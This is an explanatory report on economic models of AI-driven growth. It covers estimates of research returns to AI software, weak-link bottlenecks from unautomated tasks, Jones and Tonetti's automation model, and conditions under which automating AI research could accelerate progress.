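The same condition can be stated in terms of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Each doubling of the horizon must improve the agent's research enough to more than double the horizon of the next generation. Cunningham and Shetty present this part as a proof of concept and don't estimate the shape of the tree. Their model also leaves out AI's help to human researchers and the computing power needed for experiments. Tadepalli adds that the model treats AI labour as plentiful, so it gives no role to efficiency gains that let the same chips run more automated researchers.

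### Estimates of r for software

Most estimates of r come from dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, or from fitting the research production function to the same kind of data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compare these methods in *Estimating Idea Production*. The simple ratio needs little data but gives only a rough answer. Linear regression works better when there is enough data. Their own statistical models allow for uneven progress, as with the chess program Stockfish, whose efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. Where data are scarce, the models also use prior assumptions about plausible values.

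Davidson and Houlden start with the resulting figure for computer vision, 1.4, and adjust it to cover AI software as a whole. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, raise it to about 4. They then reduce it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines for finding new algorithms. Finally, they expect the easiest improvements to run out, which lowers r to 1.2 by 2030.

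The adjustments leave r close to its starting value, but each one is large and uncertain. For the first adjustment, experiments on small models suggest multiplying by about 1.7, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. With the other adjustments unchanged, using 1.7 would give a final median estimate for r of about 1.0, which is on the borderline of acceleration, while using 2.5 would give about 1.5, which is clearly above it.

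Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use two measures of research effort. Counting published papers gives central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, with the highest for language models. Their other measure combines OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew at a rate of 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and algorithmic efficiency at 1.1, all in natural logarithms. Giving computing power a weight of 0.67, its approximate share of research spending, the result is

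r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

| Technology | Source | Basis | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | Past efficiency gains | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | Past efficiency gains | 1.4 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | Past efficiency gains | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which look for ways to satisfy sets of logical conditions | Erdil and colleagues | Past efficiency gains | 1.28 to 6.90 |
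| Linear programming, used to plan the best use of limited resources | Erdil and colleagues | Past efficiency gains | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Published papers | Above 1, as is the whole 90% interval |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 |
| AI software as a whole | Davidson and Houlden | Vision estimate with adjustments | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
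| AI algorithms | Cunningham and colleagues | Ratio of growth rates | About 1 |

The ranges for the first five technologies are 90% intervals, while Davidson and Houlden chose theirs by judgement, from a third of their median to three times it. Only the interval for SAT solvers and the language-model interval based on published papers lie entirely above 1. Tadepalli's separate figure for efficiency, 1.07 with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, is also close to the threshold of 1.

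Several of the estimates around 1 share inputs, so they don't independently confirm one another. Davidson and Houlden's figure starts from that of Erdil and colleagues. The OpenAI calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as do Cunningham and colleagues. An error in one of these inputs would shift every estimate that relies on it.

The estimates also differ in how much they adjust for a fixed supply of computing power. For the case where AI companies add automated researchers but no chips for experiments, Ho and Whitfill's baseline cuts all their estimates by about two thirds, to below 1. Davidson and Houlden's corresponding adjustment cuts r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. Much of the disagreement about whether software alone could sustain acceleration comes from this adjustment.

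### Why the past is a poor guide to r

The first difficulty is deciding which research to count. Residual connections, which language models commonly use, drew heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only papers on language therefore misses some of the effort behind better language models, but counting all vision papers too would include a lot of irrelevant work. OpenAI's researchers also build on ideas from universities. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than the AI companies, in which case including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

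The choice of which researchers to count can decide the result. If a chess program's efficiency doubles four times while the number of people working on leading chess programs doubles five times, r is 0.8. If we instead count the wider community of researchers on game-playing programs, and it doubled only twice, r is 2. Erdil and colleagues see a case for both kinds of measure. The same problem arises outside software. Economists who measured research returns across several industries gave up on using the falling price of light because work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they could not assemble a matching record of that research.

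Erdil and colleagues found that often none of the available measures of research effort explains progress significantly better than an equation with λ set to zero, in which effort has no effect. Nobody believes that equation, but the data make it hard to rule out or to tell which measure is best. When efficiency and effort both rise fairly steadily, many different relationships between them fit about equally well. Anything else that grew over the same years, such as computing power, could also be responsible for part of the progress.

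Progress is also hard to measure. Estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve range from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of leading models to 10-fold for all software improvements together. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold improvement and assume that research effort also triples, so their r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. With the same growth in effort, r would be 0.83 for a 2.5-fold improvement and 2.1 for a 10-fold improvement.

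This uncertainty also affects their conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. Because AI does only part of the research today, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by the gain in research productivity from each point on their capabilities index and by the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The result is the strength of the loop, and a strength of 1 would sustain acceleration. They put the number of points at 6.5, so with r at 1, each point would have to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%, to reach that threshold. The observed gain is 9%, which gives a strength of roughly 0.6. With r at 2.1 and everything else unchanged, the strength would be about 1.2. The 9% comes from Anthropic engineers' estimate that AI made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, so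 the true strength could also be well below 0.6.

The usual method of estimating r, dividing one growth rate by the other, also works only while progress is steady, and a working feedback loop would make progress unsteady. Research effort may already be changing abruptly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their estimate because they don't know how much OpenAI spends on it.

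Even a perfect estimate from past data would have to be extrapolated far beyond that data. Economists developed the research production function for whole economies, where the number of researchers and the level of productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research effort many times over within a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The equation also measures research effort by the number of researchers, but AI systems could become smarter as well as more numerous, and there is little evidence on how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth.

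Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now teach us more than further analysis of old data. For example, a company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much each team improves an algorithm. Researchers could also test how much of the measured progress comes from better training data, and whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. The last test is the hardest because it needs enough computing power to train a leading model.

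## Weak links: how unautomated tasks hold back the total

Comparing λ with β shows whether progress would accelerate if AI did all the research. While people still do part of it, their tasks also limit the pace. An essential task that improves slowly is called a weak link, and weak links also limit the wider economy, where most tasks aren't research. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that we each have 100 million times as many transistors on our desktop computers as people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

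The weak-link idea is older than modern AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) connects it to economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### The gain from infinitely good machines

How much richer would an economy be if machines did some of its tasks infinitely well? Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for this. Put the tasks that machines perfect in one group and all other tasks in another. X is the amount of work done in the perfected group, Z is the amount in the other group, and output Y follows from

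Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a·X^((σ−1)/σ) + b·Z^((σ−1)/σ)

This is the earlier formula for two tasks, except that the weights a and b no longer have to be equal. With σ below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. At σ = 0.5, for example, it is −1, so the right-hand side is simply a/X + b/Z. As X grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and leaves

Y_new = b^(σ/(σ−1)) · Z

The weight b is hard to observe, but the share of total costs that goes to each group is not. In a competitive market, the other group's share is b·(Z/Y)^((σ−1)/σ). If s is the share of costs that went to the perfected tasks beforehand, this must equal 1 − s. Dividing new output by old output then gives

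Y_new / Y_old = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

So the gain depends only on s and σ.

| Tasks that machines perfect | Share of costs (s) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +4% |
| Cognitive work, low estimate | 33% | +11% | +19% | +50% | +125% |
| Cognitive work, high estimate | 50% | +19% | +35% | +100% | +300% |
| Nearly everything | 95% | +111% | +261% | +1,900% | +39,900% |

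Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so even infinitely good software would add little to output at any of these values. Jones and Tonetti also make the calculation for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. They give the gain at σ = 0.3 as 18%, slightly less than the formula's 19%. An economy growing at 2% a year would grow by about that much in nine years.

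According to Conversable Economist, Jones's 2026 article also gives a gain of 19%, but with cognitive labour making up 50% of all inputs. The formula gives this result when σ is 0.2. With σ at 0.3, the same share would produce a gain of 35%.

The calculation holds everything else fixed, so it probably understates the gains. If machines took over all cognitive work, many of the people who used to do it could move to the remaining tasks and raise Z. Research is also cognitive work, and new ideas could improve the remaining tasks. The formula describes only the immediate rise in the level of output, before either of these happens.

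### Baumol's cost disease

When some tasks improve much faster than others, spending shifts towards the slow ones. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere, so a concert becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

In the earlier example, machines do 100 units of one task, people do 1 unit of an equally important one, and σ is 0.5. The machines' task receives only 1% of all spending, and doubling it to 200 units raises output by only half a percent. As machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, each further improvement adds less to output.

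Jones and Tonetti find this pattern in computers. In the late 1990s, the share of American business income that went to the owners of computing equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%. It has since fallen to 3.0% because the price of computers fell faster than their use grew. The earlier rise shows that the share can also increase for a while as computers take on new tasks. The figures come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

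The people who do the slow tasks can benefit. Coey (2026) considers the extreme case, with σ at zero, where output equals either the work that AI can do or the bottleneck work that it cannot, whichever is smaller. Once AI work is plentiful, output depends entirely on bottleneck work, and the people who can supply it prosper. Radiologists are a possible example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. According to Jones (2026), in slides also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, there are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more, because the job has many parts besides reading scans.

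Research has a similar problem. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who argues that any steps of the research process that are hard to improve will become bottlenecks and limit how much AI can speed up the whole process. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also points to a model in which growth can still explode despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads fast enough.

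### Is 0.3 the right elasticity?

As the table shows, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the gain from perfect cognitive machines from 19% to 50%. Some other models of AI and growth use values of σ as high as 0.67, which would increase the gain to about 125%.

Jones and Tonetti have no direct estimate of σ between tasks, so they start from studies of σ between capital and labour. A review of many such studies puts it at 0.3 on average, while two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures should be upper limits for σ between tasks. When machines get cheaper, companies use more of them on tasks that are already automated, but they also automate more tasks. This makes capital look easier to substitute for labour than it is when the set of automated tasks is fixed. σ between tasks could therefore be below 0.3 if the review's average is right, or well above 0.3 if the estimate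 of 0.7 is right.

In this model, σ describes how well tasks replace one another, whoever does them. More diagnoses don't make up for a lack of nursing, whether a doctor or an AI system makes the diagnoses. So even if AI is more flexible than any earlier machine, that alone is no reason to reject old estimates of σ. The model would represent that flexibility as a larger number of automated tasks.

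*Comment on Barnett (2025)* discusses a much more optimistic estimate. Barnett argued that σ between work that people can do remotely and all other work is far above 1, so a large supply of cheap remote work could raise output enormously even if nobody automated physical work. The paper replies that an average σ for the whole economy cannot rule out a bottleneck. Suppose that most physical work is in shops, which online services can largely replace, and a small part is in repairing power lines, which they cannot. Measured across all physical work, σ would look high. But once online services had replaced the shops, the power lines would still need repairs, and the old estimate would not measure how well the economy could do without those repairs.

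Anthropic's estimates show how much this assumption can matter. According to The Scaffold's newsletter article *The work that remains*, the company calculated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if the gains on separate tasks could simply be added up. Setting σ to 0.5 reduced the figure to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, and allowing for failed attempts reduced it to 0.6. Anthropic chose the value of σ and then calculated the result, so the estimates don't really test the O-ring theory, although the article treats them as its first large-scale confirmation.

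### Automation since 1950

To find out how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti break down American productivity growth, the part of output growth that more capital and labour don't explain. They let machines and people improve at different rates on each task.

A company switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so on the day of the switch it saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the person mostly doesn't. If machines improve 3.6% a year faster than people, a machine that only just replaced a worker will do the task at about half the worker's cost after twenty years. Productivity growth is therefore

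baseline + (machines' share of costs) × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

where the baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that affects productivity. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures in percent per year are roughly

1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

The baseline is close to zero, so practically all the growth came from machines improving faster than people.

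The estimate of −0.1 comes from a measure of labour's productivity that grew by 2.3% a year. Automation contributed to this growth by concentrating people on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this effect is x/(1−σ), which is 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4%. Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves −0.1.

For this step, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks companies automate first use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex mathematics, tend to be easier for machines than tasks that are easy for people, such as walking and seeing. If the newly automated tasks used more labour than average, the baseline would be even lower and the machines' advantage larger.

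The weakest part of the evidence is x, the pace of automation. No statistics office records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They had it list essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do, then estimate from published sources how far the industry had automated each task in a series of past years. For private business as a whole, the estimated automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Weak links would explain why labour still receives more than half of the economy's income despite the high 2023 share, since automated tasks become cheap and take up little of the spending.

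With these estimates, Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at their actual rate, but only on the third of tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. At least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened. In the industries for which the experiment starts in 1987, the loss of productivity growth by 2017 would have been smaller: 57% in motor vehicles, 50% in both retail and software, and 20% in computers.

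| Assumption | Machines' yearly advantage over people | Productivity growth lost since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 points | No figure |

All these numbers are minimum estimates for private business. A loss of more than 100% means productivity would have fallen. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines nearly disappears. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates the "weak link" in their results. In that version, the machines' advantage was at least 5 points and the lost growth was essentially 100%. They say they will refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

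### Can new methods bypass a task?

A business can sometimes find a way to do without a bottleneck task instead of automating it, but a model with a fixed list of essential tasks seems to rule this out.

Jones and Tonetti deal with this by defining tasks broadly and letting the methods change. Farmers have always had to till the soil. They once did it by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. A new method counts as an improvement in machines' or people's productivity at the old task, so the historical figures already include past bypasses of this kind. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which inventors create new goods that need new tasks. It was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

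This answer works better for the theory than for the measurements. For motor vehicles, ChatGPT could list only tasks that manufacturers performed both in 1950 and today. Any task they eliminated in between would be missing, unless it was part of a broader task that still exists. For example, the list would omit fitting carburettors, since modern cars use fuel injection, but it could include supplying the engine with fuel. If companies often escape weak links by dropping narrow tasks, estimates based on the surviving tasks could overstate how persistent bottlenecks are.

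### The loop from automation to ideas

Jones and Tonetti then turn their account of the past into a model of the future, in which automation leads to new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. The stock of ideas, Q, grows according to a research production function:

dQ/dt = q·R·Q^(−2)

R is the output spent on research, a constant share of total output, and q is a constant. In the notation used earlier, λ is 1 and β is 3, so once the stock of ideas has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research.

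Diminishing returns this steep would usually stop a feedback loop, but each idea has a large effect on machine productivity. Machine productivity on task i is Q^θ·f(i), where Q is the stock of ideas and f(i) is lower for tasks that are harder to automate. With θ at 4.13, the value that fits private business, doubling Q makes machines about 17 times as productive but people only 1.4 times as productive. Companies respond by automating more tasks, output rises, and the economy spends more on research, which produces more ideas.

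Whether this loop can sustain an acceleration without population growth depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). They calculate it for the case in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. It is approximately

Φ ≈ (improvement of people + x/(1−σ)) / (initial growth of total output)

When Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth, set at 1% a year. The paper presents two calibrations as extremes.

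| | Machines improve as in the past | The whole economy improves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person, at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Eventual result | 19% a year, after a very long time | Infinite income around 2060 |

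If machines improve as in the past, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. Even in the fast case, weak links slow the explosion. The full model takes about 40 years to reach infinity, compared with 23 years for a simple equation with the same Φ and initial growth.

Those 40 years start in 2020, with growth already at 4.2%. Jones still puts actual American growth at roughly 2%, so 2060 is better read as four decades after the whole economy starts to improve like the computer industry.

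The slow case is also less secure than its modest numbers suggest, because Φ is so close to 1. Putting σ = 0.5 into the approximation gives

(0.5 + 2 × 1.7) / 3 = 1.3

which would mean an eventual explosion even with automation at its historical pace. A full recalibration would change other inputs too, but it would not take much to cross the line. In fact, the main calibration in the January version was above it. Between January and March, the paper's own answer for an economy that follows historical patterns changed from explosive growth to very high but finite growth, though the predictions for the next few decades changed little.

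In his slides of May 2026, Jones presents newer simulations and renames the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In this case, growth now starts at 4.7% and reaches 13% by 2040, compared with nearly 10% in the March paper. The case that continues past trends barely differs from the paper's version, with growth still at or below 3% at every date marked on the graph. Jones's summary is that growth could explode, "but slowly". His example is self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since a 2005 race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

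Weak links slow the economic gains from AI, but Jones argues that they could bring some dangers forward, because damaging a single link can break a whole chain. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering would do little for GDP, but someone malicious could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### If 3% of tasks always need people

The simulations also vary what happens to the last few tasks. In one variant, machines eventually do every task. In another, 3% of tasks always need people. In the baseline, which lies between these, the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

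If machines can do every task, output depends only on machines, which can build more machines and keep improving, so growth explodes in both calibrations. But if 3% of tasks always need people, income can never become infinite. The automated tasks become practically free, all income eventually goes to labour, and long-run growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5% a year, which is slower than the economy grows today.

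Its level of income would still be far higher. By the formula above, perfecting tasks that account for 95% of costs makes output 3.6 times as large if σ is 0.3, and 20 times as large if σ is 0.5.

If machines improve as they have in the past, the three variants are indistinguishable for about 75 years. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde (2026) summarises a February talk on an earlier version, in which even full automation led to infinite income only after about two centuries. Whether a few tasks will always need people therefore hardly affects the slow forecast for this century. In the fast case, it determines within about 40 years whether growth explodes or comes back down.

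Jones and Tonetti think that people will probably keep some tasks for decades, such as teaching in a kindergarten, replacing the wiring in an old building, calming a dementia patient at night, closing a sensitive business deal and playing professional sport. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests a different candidate, verifying what AI has done. Machines could then produce more and more work, but the amount people can safely use would grow only as fast as they can check it. The same paper describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which machines eventually take over every task essential to growth, after which more computing power can raise output without more human labour.

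Labour's share of income in the baseline depends on how quickly machines improve at the last tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's version, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero, but people still receive over 60% of income because wages on those tasks rise enough to offset the decline. But in Farboodi and colleagues' model, machines learn from data and improve at newly automated tasks fast enough to keep pace with their performance on older ones. With σ below 1, automation rises steadily towards 100% and overcomes Baumol's cost disease, so practically all income eventually goes to the owners of machines.

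### Does the past limit the future?

The strongest disagreement with Jones and Tonetti concerns their use of history. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts their model as a good way to measure past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy soon. He was responding to the January version of Jones and Tonetti's work, which did not yet include the case based on the computer industry.

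One of his objections is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at whichever task was holding them back. Jones and Tonetti could answer that companies always had this incentive, so the historical rate of automation already reflects it. That is a good reply if research works roughly as it did before, but a weaker one if AI makes research much easier to redirect, for example because a company can assign thousands of automated researchers to a bottleneck as soon as it appears.

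Because the model has a single stock of ideas, it also cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI. Research in the model gets faster only when the whole economy produces more and spends more on research. The model therefore omits a software feedback loop inside one AI company, which could run for years before it noticeably affected GDP. Coey also expects AI to change the research production function itself, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

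Coey suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that companies can accumulate much faster than people. The model already lets machines replace people completely on any automated task, so calling some machines workers would not change much by itself. The addition would matter if digital workers could grow in number faster than ordinary capital, or if they could do the tasks that machines take over last in the model.

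Coey's point about joint production is harder to answer. Jones and Tonetti assume that either people or machines do each task, and that better computers don't make people better at purely human tasks. But people often use AI as an assistant. In the variant where 3% of tasks always need people, long-run growth equals the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection to be consistent with the low baseline in their historical data. If AI assistants could raise it to 3%, growth would settle at 3% too. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and he hasn't calculated how much any of his would change the forecasts.

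In July 2026, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor predicted growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the 13% in Moore's Law Everywhere. He doesn't dispute the σ of 0.2 used in the version of the paper he read, but he thinks it will stop mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. He expects that around 2030, when robots should be able to do general-purpose work as well as a typical person. He thinks AI broke with the historical trend about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they had learned from one task to another. In his view, the break doesn't show up in the paper because the technology had not spread far enough by the time the data end, between 2017 and 2023.

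Both sides could therefore use the same equations. Bayesian Investor expects the model would produce his growth forecast if given his dates for automation. His evidence for those dates is mostly about cognitive tasks, such as the growing length of the tasks AI can complete in METR's tests, but he also cites some demonstrations of robot dexterity. He infers that physical work will follow a similar path, with only ordinary engineering problems in the way. Jones's experience with self-driving cars suggests a slower path, since that technology impressed people long before it could replace many drivers.

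*Workflows and Automation* gives a reason the early data might mislead. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. When machines can do only the first few tasks in such a group, people may keep doing them by hand to stay skilled at the rest, so output hardly changes. Automating the remaining tasks then has a larger effect, because the company can use machines for the whole group. Small gains so far could therefore be followed by much larger ones, even if the technology doesn't improve any faster.

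Even full automation of human labour would leave some weak links. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the limits on growth after 2030, and Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Jones and Tonetti leave land and energy out, which is why full automation can lead to infinite income in their model.

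## How fast automation must advance to outrun the weak links

If 3% of tasks always need people, output in Jones and Tonetti's model can never become infinite. If the human share keeps shrinking, the limit that human tasks place on output keeps rising. The weak-link argument then depends on whether automation raises that limit fast enough to outpace diminishing returns, which make each further improvement harder to find. Automation can do this without ever reaching 100% of tasks.

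### A rising ceiling

Take an AI company with a fixed team of L researchers, and suppose that machines do a share α of its research tasks infinitely well. Tadepalli shows that the most research the company can produce is

maximum research = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

This gain is larger than Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for perfect machines, because people now move when machines take over their tasks. With σ at 0.5, having perfect machines do half of the tasks doubles output if nobody changes tasks. If the people who did those tasks move to the other half, they double the effort there, and output quadruples.

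The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the team could produce without machines.

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 10 | 25 | 62 |
| 10% | 27 | 100 | 370 |
| 3% | 150 | 1,100 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 720 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

Every entry is finite, so if the human share stops shrinking at any of these levels, progress must eventually slow down. But the ceiling can be very high. With σ at 0.61, a company that could never automate the last 3% of its research might still do 8,000 times as much research with enough computing power.

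Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of several research sectors that help one another. They find that automating tasks fast enough is sufficient for explosive growth despite bottlenecks, even if automation is incomplete. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, regard this as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion. They add that nobody has data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

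### Two conditions

To work out how fast automation must advance, Tadepalli separates two effects of better AI technology. The first is an increase in coverage, the share of research tasks that AI can do. The second is an increase in efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it already covers. Tadepalli calls coverage "capability", but people usually take that word to include doing a task better, which counts as efficiency in this model.

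Both depend on the level of technology, A:

human share of tasks = 1 − α = A^(−μ)

efficiency = c·A^η

When A rises by 1%, the human share shrinks by μ% (mu) and efficiency rises by η%. This η is unrelated to the returns to data in Farboodi and colleagues' model. The constant c only sets the units. The numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed, so all further growth must come from better software.

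As before, the growth rate of technology is proportional to R^λ / A^β, where R is research effort. Two limits apply to R. It can't exceed the ceiling set by the human tasks, which rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Nor can it exceed the total work that people and AI can supply, which eventually rises in proportion to A^η. Putting each limit into the growth rate shows that growth keeps accelerating only if

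λη > β (the efficiency condition)

and

λμ > (1 − σ)β (the coverage condition)

The efficiency condition is the familiar r > 1. When η is 1, it becomes λ > β, the earlier condition for full automation. The coverage condition applies because people still do some of the work. It is hardest to meet when σ is zero and gets easier as tasks become better substitutes.

A numerical example shows what happens when only one of the conditions holds. Let λ and β be 1 and σ be 0.5. The conditions are then η > 1 and μ > 0.5. At the start, people and machines can supply equal amounts of work. The table shows the growth rate of technology relative to its starting value.

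| Level of technology | Both conditions hold (η = 1.5, μ = 1) | Only efficiency is fast enough (η = 1.5, μ = 0.25) | Only coverage is fast enough (η = 0.5, μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 256 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

If AI's efficiency grows fast enough but automation does not, AI can do 64 times as much work by the time technology reaches 16, while people still have to do half of the tasks. Total research is then 3.9 times its original amount, just below the ceiling of 4. Making AI even more efficient would add almost nothing, because the tasks left to people limit total research, as in Baumol's cost disease.

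If coverage advances fast enough but efficiency does not, AI could do 94% of the tasks by the same point, but the chips can supply only four times as much work as the human team. People therefore go back to helping with tasks that AI could do, as in the earlier example of a ten-person team. Even an AI system that can do every research task is of limited use to a company that can run only thirty copies of it. Efficiency gains increase the number of automated researchers, just as population growth increases the number of human ones, and a research workforce of fixed size can't overcome diminishing returns.

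In these equations, people always have some tasks left to do, however good the technology becomes, but technology still becomes infinite in finite time if both conditions hold. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year leads to a higher but constant growth rate. In these equations, automation speeds up as technology improves, so growth can keep accelerating.

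### From time horizons to an automated share

Efficiency is hard enough to measure, but coverage is harder, since no public list shows which AI research tasks machines can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. But it has published only the totals, so Tadepalli turns to METR's time horizon instead. Four assumptions connect the horizon to the automated share:

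- The time a skilled person needs for a task measures how difficult the task is for AI.
- An AI system can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it.
- Tasks count in proportion to their length, so a ten-hour task has ten times the weight of a one-hour task.
- Among long tasks, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls as a power of T. Statisticians call this a Pareto tail.

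With h for the time horizon, these assumptions give

human share = F₀ · (h/h₀)^(−k)

h₀ is the length at which the Pareto tail begins, and F₀ is the share of working hours in tasks longer than that. The tail index k determines how quickly the remaining work runs out as the horizon grows. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, from the tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours. Since 2^(−1.31) is about 0.4, every doubling of the horizon leaves people with 40% of the work they had before, so AI takes over about 60% of the remainder.

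In METR's collection, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the working hours. The formula then gives:

| Time horizon | Share of work left to people |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 74% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 16 hours | 12% |
| 32 hours | 5% |

Tadepalli's conclusions depend only on the rate at which the human share shrinks, which is k times the growth rate of the horizon, and not on these levels. The time horizon refers to a 50% success rate, which is too low for many kinds of work, but this doesn't matter much because METR's original study found the same doubling time at an 80% success rate.

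### The coverage return

Neither μ nor β can be observed by itself, because the level of technology has no natural unit. Tadepalli therefore rewrites each condition as a ratio of growth rates, as economists do to estimate r. The coverage return is the number of times the ceiling on research doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The condition holds if this return is above 1. The calculation needs five inputs, with growth rates in natural logarithms per year.

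| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index, k | 1.31 | METR's tasks longer than four hours |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | A doubling every 131 days since 2023 |
| Software's share of that growth | 0.46 | Better algorithms, as opposed to more training compute |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | The value in GATE, a model of AI automation by the research institute Epoch AI |
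| Growth of research effort | 0.86 | Staff at leading AI companies, growing about 2.4-fold a year |

Software's share matters because a feedback loop that runs on software alone would not get the larger training runs that produced the rest of the growth. The coverage return is

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

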